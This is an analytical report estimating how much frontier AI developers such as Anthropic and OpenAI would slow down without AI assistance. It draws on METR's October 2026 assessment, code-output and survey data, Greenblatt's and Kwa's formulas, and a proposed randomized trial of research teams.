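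Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between benchmark performance and real work is still large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' general capability scores. AI could still save substantial time despite shorter horizons on real work, since people can divide a project into pieces that a model can manage.

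A task-by-task trial can also miss gains. Someone who normally runs five agents at once gets less from AI when an experimenter times one task at a time. AI may also make it worth trying ideas that nobody would have pursued by hand, and those ideas would never appear on a list of tasks to be done both with and without it. These gains matter more as agents become able to work alone for longer, so a short trial may not always exaggerate the loss from withholding AI.

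### A direct test

None of these experiments randomly assigns different models to research teams and measures their progress. A trial that did so could start with teams of similar size and skill that agree, before being assigned, to work under any of three conditions: using the best available model for everything, using a fallback model, or using no AI. All teams would start from the same code and pursue the same goal, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a set level of performance. After a few months, an independent group would test each team's method in a larger training run.

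Assigning whole teams to work with or without AI would stop people from keeping their most AI-dependent tasks out of the trial. METR considered a similar design, in which each developer either always or never uses AI, but noted that it makes people more reluctant to join and effects harder to detect. Higher pay and a shorter, more intensive trial would help recruitment. Teams that quit after being refused AI should still count in their group's results, because leaving them out would bring back the bias of METR's second trial.

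Every team has to have the same amount of compute for experiments. Otherwise managers might give more chips to the teams that produce more ideas, and nobody could separate the effect of the model from that of the chips. The trial also has to measure research progress, not only hours saved, or withholding AI assistance could appear to slow progress much more than it does. By Cotra's rough estimate, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double the pace of AI capabilities progress.

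The organizers should fix the number of chips and the hours they are available, not the amount of useful calculation. If AI helps a team write faster kernels and so run more experiments, those extra experiments are part of what the team would lose without AI. The organizers would also have to decide whether the chips that run the AI count toward each team's allowance. If they do, the teams without AI get more compute for experiments, as a laboratory would if it stopped using a model. A separate allowance would isolate the value of the model's labor but ignore the compute needed to run it.

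Comparing the best model with the fallback would show how much an ordinary restriction slows progress, while comparing it with no AI would show the effect of a complete ban. The first effect is much harder to detect. In the earlier example, Greenblatt's formula gave algorithmic progress of 1.77 times the unaided speed with the best model and 1.46 times with the fallback. The number of teams needed also depends on how much teams naturally differ. If a fairly strong team makes about 1.65 times as much progress as a typical one (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm of progress), the organizers would need about 12 teams per group to compare the best model with no AI, but nearly 110 per group to compare it with the fallback. These sizes would give an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5% significance level.

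Few organizations have that many comparable research teams. Having each team work under all three conditions, on different problems and in random order, would remove much of the variation between teams. But what a team learned from the best model could still help it after it lost access. Giving half the teams in each group twice as many chips would show whether compute limits what AI can add, but the trial would need to be even larger.

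A single numerical goal would favor the kind of work that models already do best, so some teams should also choose their own research questions. Specialists could then grade the results without knowing which model each team had used. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a related form of review, in which researchers who had written the original AI research papers assessed new papers written by agents.

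University teams could run a version of this trial with public models, but it would measure the loss to researchers behind the frontier. To measure the loss at the frontier, a leading developer would have to run the trial on its own staff with its best unreleased model, and accept slower progress from the teams working without it. Even then, a trial of a few months would end before weaker research tools had led to weaker successor models, so it could not measure how the slowdown might compound under a permanent ban.

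## Measurements of AI-driven speed-up inside AI companies

Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from comparing a leading company's pace before and after its researchers came to rely on AI. METR made this comparison inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because much else changed at Anthropic over the same period, but it measures finished models instead of two-hour tasks, and it includes models that Anthropic has never released.

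### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly for analyzing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

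*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. But METR learned when models had become available to most employees. That date matters more than the public launch date, because employees can start using a model to help develop its successor as soon as they have access to it.

### About twice the earlier pace

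METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that this interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

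When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 may still be right for Anthropic. Which explanation is correct matters for withholding, because a company that has sped up by a factor of 1.4 has much less to lose than one that has nearly doubled its pace.

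Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), argues that the acceleration is hard to dismiss because Anthropic's newer, unreleased models continue the steeper trend. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

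Even with those models included, the comparison may exaggerate the speed-up in the year that followed late 2025, because Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow before then. Anthropic's models also now score near the maximum on many benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

### How much of it comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but much less sure of the 80% figure. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

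One researcher METR interviewed said staff now test many ideas they would once have skipped because coding each one used to take up to two days. A trial that compares individual tasks with and without AI would not measure this gain. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. If so, withholding AI assistance would leave much of the speedup in place, because the new staff would remain.

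METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The public evidence therefore can't show whether a shift of experiment compute toward capabilities contributed. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer that question, because experiments use separate compute.

The speedup comes mainly from AI helping human researchers rather than running research by itself. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Under a ban, Anthropic would mainly lose help for its staff, who could still do the work, but more slowly.

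### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The lost details would be the best test of the formulas in the earlier sections. For instance, a direct estimate of algorithmic progress would remove the need to assume that algorithms supply two thirds of all AI progress. Information on bottlenecks would help show whether Anthropic is shorter of chips or of research labor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot see why METR reached that conclusion.

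METR reports that Anthropic made the redactions to protect confidential material that might speed up its competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The Fable 5 restriction follows the same reasoning, but it limits a model's help instead of the sharing of knowledge. If McCandlish is right, rivals could gain a good deal from learning how Anthropic works, even without access to its best models.

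### What Anthropic had reported in August

METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic published three months earlier. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that this speed-up is relative to how fast the work would go without AI, which is the comparison needed to estimate the effect of withholding it.

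The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

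The two phrases mean almost the same thing for the question of withholding. Losing a speed-up of 1.97 would slow a company by 49%, compared with 50% for a speed-up of 2. The distinction mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company describing this threshold as a potential early warning of a far faster, compounding acceleration.

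METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said that they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. When Anthropic filed to sell shares, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

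Cotra's conclusion depends on the baseline as well as the estimate. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, whereas METR used the average rate over a period that included a slow stretch. So a pace twice METR's baseline could be less than twice the policy's baseline.

The August report also describes CoBench, a test built from problems that came up in Anthropic's own work and that staff eventually solved. It measures how often a model can find a problem's root cause, and it excludes problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could already diagnose reliably. Anthropic reported a score of 62.8% and thought that about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Anthropic can therefore believe that AI has nearly doubled the company's pace while still needing its researchers.

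Anthropic's evidence had improved since its February report. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that it did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might substantially speed up research well before it could replace researchers. By November, METR thought AI was substantially speeding up research but could not yet replace researchers.

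### What a complete ban would cost

METR did not estimate how much Anthropic would slow down without AI, but its figures allow a rough calculation. Set the pace of the earlier period at 1 and the current pace at 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it contributes 0.8, and removing it leaves a pace of 1.2. That is 40% slower than today, so a year's progress would take 20 months. In general:

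loss = (AI's share of the acceleration) × (current pace − 1) / (current pace)

| Current pace | Pace without AI, if AI's share is 80% | Loss at 80% | Loss if AI's share is 50% | Loss if AI's share is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% | 12% | 23% |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 23% | 14% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 53% | 33% | 67% |

Uncertainty about both the pace and AI's share allows losses anywhere from 12% to 67%. If AI's share is fixed at METR's guess of 80%, the paces that would not have surprised METR give losses of 18% to 53%.

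The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing between March 2024 and October 2025. This is not quite true, because Anthropic's code output began to climb during 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. If AI had already made the earlier period 10% faster, removing it today would slow progress by about 45% instead of 40%. The correction is probably small, since METR's first trial found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

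It also assumes that unaided staff could return to the old pace, adjusted for whatever else has improved, even though the problems they would be working on are now harder. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further gain takes more work. She therefore thinks AI may now have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast to keep capabilities improving at twice the old rate, whereas four to nine times would have been enough at the start.

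Her figure implies a larger loss. Suppose that AI caused all of the acceleration, that algorithms supply two thirds of progress, and that labor and experiment compute are equally important to finding better algorithms. Algorithmic progress would then be running at 2.5 times its old pace. Removing a tenfold labor acceleration would divide that by about 3.2, leaving algorithmic progress at 0.8 times its old pace. Overall progress would fall from 2 times its old pace to 0.86 times, a loss of 57%, compared with 50% if ideas had not become harder to find. But the extra loss could be small, because METR reported no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further.

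The 40% also applies only to tasks whose answers someone can check. A ban might delay progress less on research judgment and other open-ended work.

Most importantly, these figures describe a lab that gives up all AI, including its own. A lab with a fallback model would slow down much less. If AI makes Anthropic 1.67 times as fast overall (2 divided by 1.2), Greenblatt's formula implies a serial labor acceleration of about 3.5 times. A fallback model that preserved 70% of that acceleration would leave Anthropic only 14% slower than it is now.

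### The pace of coding

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code each contributor at the company adds per quarter. Output per person was steady from 2021 to 2024 and then began to rise. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic wrote, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

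Anthropic's other measures track what its models can do, which gives some idea of how quickly an older fallback model goes out of date. Tom's Hardware reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. If an engineer had been forced to use a model from six months earlier, it would have succeeded on about a quarter of those tasks.

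In a recurring internal test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Real training code can be sped up much less, because engineers have already tuned it.

### From eight times the code to 2.83 times the speed

An engineer who merges eight times as much code doesn't do eight times as much research. In July, Kwa estimated how much more research such an engineer does. The serial labor acceleration of 2.83 used in the earlier examples comes from that estimate.

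The simplest version treats research as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and interpreting results. Let M be the increase in code output and h the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI helps only with coding, and the two kinds of work combine as in the Cobb-Douglas function, then:

serial labor acceleration = M^h

With M at 8 and h at one half, this is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

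The result might seem to depend on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Here σ measures that substitution, within a researcher's own job, and not the substitution between labor and compute. Let p be how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding and U the serial labor acceleration. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then:

U = [h × p^(σ−1) + (1 − h)]^(1/(σ−1))

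M = p^σ × U^(1−σ)

Nobody outside Anthropic has measured p, but M is known to be 8, so the two equations can be solved for p and U at each value of σ:

| σ between coding and other work | Speed of an hour's coding | Share of time now spent coding | Serial labor acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, extra code soon stops being useful, so researchers move their time to other work. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller gain in code per hour is enough. The overall gain is about the same in both cases because the larger hourly gain applies to a smaller share of the work.

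This near-cancellation is partly luck, because it is most complete when output has risen about 7.4-fold, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. We would learn much less from knowing the speed of coding instead of its volume. If AI made each hour of coding exactly eight times as productive, serial labor acceleration would be 2.2 with σ at 0.5 and 4.5 with σ at 2.

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to rule out the extreme case in which code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. If researchers had spent half their time coding and AI then made coding instant, they could double their other work and would need only twice as much code. In that case, an eightfold rise would mean that much of the new code was useless.

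Kwa's estimate of serial labor acceleration depends much more on the share of time spent coding before AI than on σ. He chose one half for that share because it was roughly the median answer from people he asked, and he calls it substantially uncertain. The acceleration would be 1.87 with a share of 30% and 4.29 with a share of 70%. By Greenblatt's formula, losing all AI help would reduce the overall pace by 21% in the first case and 45% in the second, compared with 34% in Kwa's central case.

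### Wordy code, useless code and wasted time

These calculations assume that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024, but it may be worth less, because models tend to write longer programs than people do. In METR's first trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI added 1.83 times as many lines on the tasks where METR allowed AI. This estimate is rough (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57) and comes from older models. If Anthropic's code had become longer by the same factor, real output would have risen 4.4-fold instead of eightfold, and serial labor acceleration would be 2.09.

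Kwa doubts that wordiness can explain much more than this. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. Since newer models do not seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, most of the later rise probably reflects additional work.

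That work may still have little value. People at METR write a lot of code with AI that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and Anthropic's staff may do the same. Some of Anthropic's new code also goes into products such as Claude Code, its programming assistant, which can earn money without improving the next model. Kwa's equations account for extra code becoming less valuable, but only to the extent that researchers choose their tasks sensibly.

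Researchers may divide their time poorly. Coding with AI can be more enjoyable than their other work, and managers can see its results more easily. Anthropic says it does not reward its staff for how much code they write, but people may still care about a number everyone can see. Suppose that σ is 1, so researchers should still spend half their time coding, but they now spend 70%. They produce eight times as much code but do only 60% as much of everything else. The serial labor acceleration is then 2.19, even if every line of code is useful.

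Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks Kwa put too much weight on a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold and the conclusion no longer holds.

| Adjustment to the eightfold rise | Serial labor acceleration | Overall speed-up | Loss with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 1.51 | 34% |
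| Researchers spend 70% of their time coding when 50% would be best | 2.19 | 1.36 | 26% |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 2.09 | 1.33 | 25% |
| AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is worthless | 1.63 | 1.21 | 17% |

The last two columns apply Greenblatt's formula to each case. After considering these objections, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 for serial labor acceleration, which implies a loss of 30%. This estimate covers only help with coding, so the loss would be larger if AI also helps researchers choose experiments or interpret results.

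The code figures agree reasonably well with METR's benchmark figures, which come from different data. Kwa's method gives a serial labor acceleration of 1.6 for the end of 2025 and 2.8 by the middle of 2026, and METR's central figures imply about 3.5 for October. The low number for late 2025 also fits METR's view that something besides AI did much to start the acceleration. On these estimates, a complete ban would have reduced the overall pace by 16% at the end of 2025 and by 34% in the middle of 2026. The agreement is only approximate, because Greenblatt's formula links the two sets of figures and its exponents are guesses.

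## What AI researchers say in surveys and interviews

Researchers have their own views on how much extra labor helps a laboratory, which the exponents in Greenblatt's formula reflect. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees had to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, with the same skills but each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labor would rise 900-fold. The company would get enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would grow only at the usual rate.

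### Nine hundred times the labor

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress as a whole | Faster experiments from using smaller runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times for 30 years' worth | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | More than the 1.5 to 2 times from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times | 10 times |
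| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for 10 years' worth | 15% to 20% |

Forethought summarizes the overall speed-ups as 2 to 20 times, although the first researcher's lowest estimate falls below that range. All the estimates are far smaller than the 900-fold rise in labor. Most of the researchers said this was because experiments take time to run. One said that jobs were already queuing for chips. Another could list many promising changes to model design and training data, but would still need compute to test each one.

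Small experiments take little compute and are mostly limited by the time it takes to code them, so the copies would help a lot with them. But some methods only work on large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but might not improve GPT-2. The five researchers agreed little about the value of small runs (see the last column of the table).

These answers concern an imaginary company with 900 times its normal labor, but they can be used to estimate how much a real developer would slow down without AI. Under the CES formula, with Greenblatt's weights and a third of progress coming from training compute, an overall speed-up of 1.5 implies a σ of about 0.4, and a speed-up of 20 implies about 0.94. A developer with a serial labor acceleration of 2.83 would then lose 24% of its pace without AI at the lower σ and 34% at the higher. The estimated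 losses for a developer today therefore differ only modestly, although the researchers' estimates for the imaginary company differ by a factor of 13. The calculation treats 30 fast copies as one person working 900 times as fast, which probably overstates their value, so the true σ would be somewhat higher.

Forethought found the five through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

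### Where researchers feel held up

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 longer interviews from August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of them and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought models could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. One researcher at a frontier company said human time was "a very key constraint on progress". If so, losing AI labor would slow progress more than the wait for chips suggests.

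Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff have watched unreleased models improve, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies want to impress investors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. In 12 interviews, researchers expected companies to use models that can do AI research only internally, because releasing them could speed up competitors. Those researchers evidently thought that withholding such a model would put rivals at a disadvantage.

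By June 2026, some of what Forethought's interviewees had imagined was happening. Anthropic wrote that models produced so much code that human review had become a bottleneck, and that staff had more new ideas and tools than the company could pursue. One employee said people came up with the ideas and models could implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Anthropic also described research progress as depending mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly, so compute still mattered.

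Researchers are well placed to notice when a bottleneck shifts, because they can see jobs waiting for chips and code waiting for review. But those queues formed while they had AI. If a lab lost its models, the review queue might disappear and writing code could become the bottleneck again. Researchers also can't tell from the length of a queue how much slower the whole company would be without AI.

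### A fourfold gain and less than doubled progress

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. In the model's system card, published in April, Anthropic reported a similar geometric mean, an average that limits the influence of a few very high answers. It also estimated that AI had less than doubled its overall rate of progress. Kwa quotes a stronger phrase from the card, that the acceleration was "well short of" an AI-driven doubling.

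Both statements can be true because faster staff still need chips to test promising ideas at scale. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold increase in staff speed (serial labor acceleration) makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, so losing all AI help would slow Anthropic by 43%. But 1.75 is not "well short of" 2, and Anthropic arrived at a lower figure because it thought that doubling its pace would take about a 40-fold increase in staff speed. If progress rises as a power of staff speed, that implies an exponent of 0.19. A fourfold increase would then make progress 1.3 times as fast, and losing it would slow the company by 23%.

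Anthropic's August estimate of just under 2 makes an exponent of 0.19 hard to believe, because staff would have needed to be nearly 40 times as fast by then. Greenblatt's formula requires only about five times. Unless Anthropic changed its method between April and August, its April estimate of how much research labor matters was probably too low.

Staff may also have overestimated their own gains. Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, partly because many respondents might not have considered the question carefully. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff said Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic checked and found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. If the true gain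 was twofold, Greenblatt's formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.31 and a loss of 24%.

### Four meanings of productivity

Greenblatt's main complaint, in the Redwood Research post, was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "productivity" meant in the April card. It could mean at least four things:

- **Faster staff.** This is serial labor acceleration, the measure in Greenblatt's formula.
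- **More staff.** How many times larger would the company have to be, with similar people and no AI?
- **The same work.** How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
- **AI's share.** What fraction of the work do models do?

A company that would need four times as many people to replace its AI gets much less from it than one that would need its people to work four times as fast, because larger teams have to divide up tasks, coordinate and review each other's work.

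The third measure can be even more misleading, because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long. But if AI were withheld, the researcher would probably skip the website and lose very little. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that, by one engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cited them as work that would not otherwise have been done, so losing the model would not have set its research back four years.

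AI's share of the work is also hard to convert into a speed-up, because people have to direct and check what models do. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI writes three quarters of the code, but directing and checking the AI takes half as long as writing that code by hand. The researcher's work then takes 81% as long as before, which is a serial labor acceleration of only about 1.2.

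| What "four times" means | Possible serial labor acceleration | Loss of overall pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided staff would have to work four times as fast | 4 | 43% |
| The company would need four times as many staff | 2, if four times the staff achieve only as much as staff who are twice as fast | 24% |
| AI writes three quarters of the code | 1.2, in the example above | 7% |
| Last week's work would take four times as long | Barely above 1, if the extra work was optional | Close to 0% |

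The losses are calculated with Greenblatt's formula, and the last three rows depend on assumptions made for the example. A reader who replied to Redwood Research called the last two of Greenblatt's measures relatively useless because both leave out how AI changes the work a company does. This is a serious problem for estimating the effect of withholding, because a laboratory denied AI assistance can drop its least valuable work first.

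Anthropic said in June that it had asked about projects people "would have been working on regardless". This wording excludes most optional work and brings the answer closer to serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt's own guess in April was much lower, at about 1.55 for all staff and 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt had low confidence in the 1.55 and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. By Greenblatt's formula, 1.55 means an overall speed-up of 1.18, so Anthropic would be 15% slower if it gave up all AI.

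The poll also compared Mythos Preview with no AI, not with a fallback model. Anthropic's earlier survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 found a mean gain of about 2.5 times. Taken at face value, the two surveys imply that switching from Mythos Preview back to Opus 4.6 would have slowed the company by 18%. This comparison is weak because the surveys differed in size and answers about Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain.

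### How staff can misjudge their gains

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026 and tried to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. If a laboratory's staff had the same gains, the loss from withholding all AI would be 36% under Greenblatt's formula using speed, and between 12% and 24% using value.

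Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. In the two cases where it could see their work, it was confident they were overstating the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about its trial in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

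METR also asked people how much keeping their AI tools for a month would be worth to them. The median answer was 29% of salary, though some people named more than their whole salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work. It suggests that a future survey actually take away some respondents' AI access for a month, so that the answers aren't purely hypothetical.

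Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a survey of 16 staff about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. METR also doubted that staff could give well-calibrated answers, especially about the potential of a model they had not used for long.

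METR treated the small sample and the leading wording as lesser problems. Anthropic told respondents that it would use the survey to help rule a dangerous capability in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five respondents at first gave answers that implied a more capable model, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One never answered directly, but Anthropic counted that response as a no.

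The wording and follow-up questions could have made Opus 4.6 seem less capable than staff believed, whereas people usually overstate their own productivity gains, so no single correction would make all staff testimony reliable. METR recommends surveying more people, using neutral wording, and asking managers how much more value their teams produce. In April, Anthropic asked 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic asked no follow-up questions this time, but suspected that they would have lowered these numbers.

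### Forecasts of faster progress

Experts disagree about how much further AI will speed up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes some observers who expect rapid acceleration and others who see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress through 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that progress would speed up in the coming years.

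Forecast dates depend on the forecasting method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model moved its median date for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, mostly through changes to how it represents the automation of AI research. New evidence about AI had less effect. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected this by 2028. These dates do not show how much faster research would go once AI could do such tasks.

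Respondents to METR's survey expected AI's effect on the value of their own work to grow only modestly, from 2 times the value without AI in March 2026 to 2.5 times in March 2027. By Greenblatt's formula, the loss from a complete ban would grow from 24% to 30% over that year.

Kwa expected more in July, guessing that AI would double the pace of research and development once it made researchers about 3.5 times as fast, perhaps within a year. METR's October figures for Anthropic already implied about that much, which means a complete ban would slow research and development by 40%. Greenblatt's guess from April implied 15%, but part of the difference comes from the methods used, not from six months of better models.

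## Which research tasks matter most

AI helps much more with some research tasks than with others, and estimates of the overall speed-up average across them. The Fable 5 restriction removes help with only a few of these tasks, so it could slow a developer down much more or much less than one would predict from the average.

### Six phases of AI research

Epoch AI has published a list of the tasks that go into building frontier models. It took the idea from O*NET, a long-standing system for classifying all kinds of work. The list has six phases:

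| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, finished models, their use in the world, other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress and decisions |

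Until recently there was little evidence about most of these phases. Chan, Padarath and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that benchmarks mainly tested software engineering, not the choice of research ideas, and that data on how well AI can monitor training runs was limited. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) fills part of the gap. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list to classify the work of its own coding agents, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

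### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agent use at OpenAI. By August, every category had grown, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

Agents now give more technical help, which has changed how people at OpenAI work together. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they now ask them. If OpenAI lost its agents, those questions would go back to engineers who have since moved on to other work, so each hour of lost debugging help would take time from both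 a researcher and an engineer.

Total agent use at OpenAI has risen very quickly. Before June, the company's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 of these workdays per researcher for October. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. That rise agrees with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

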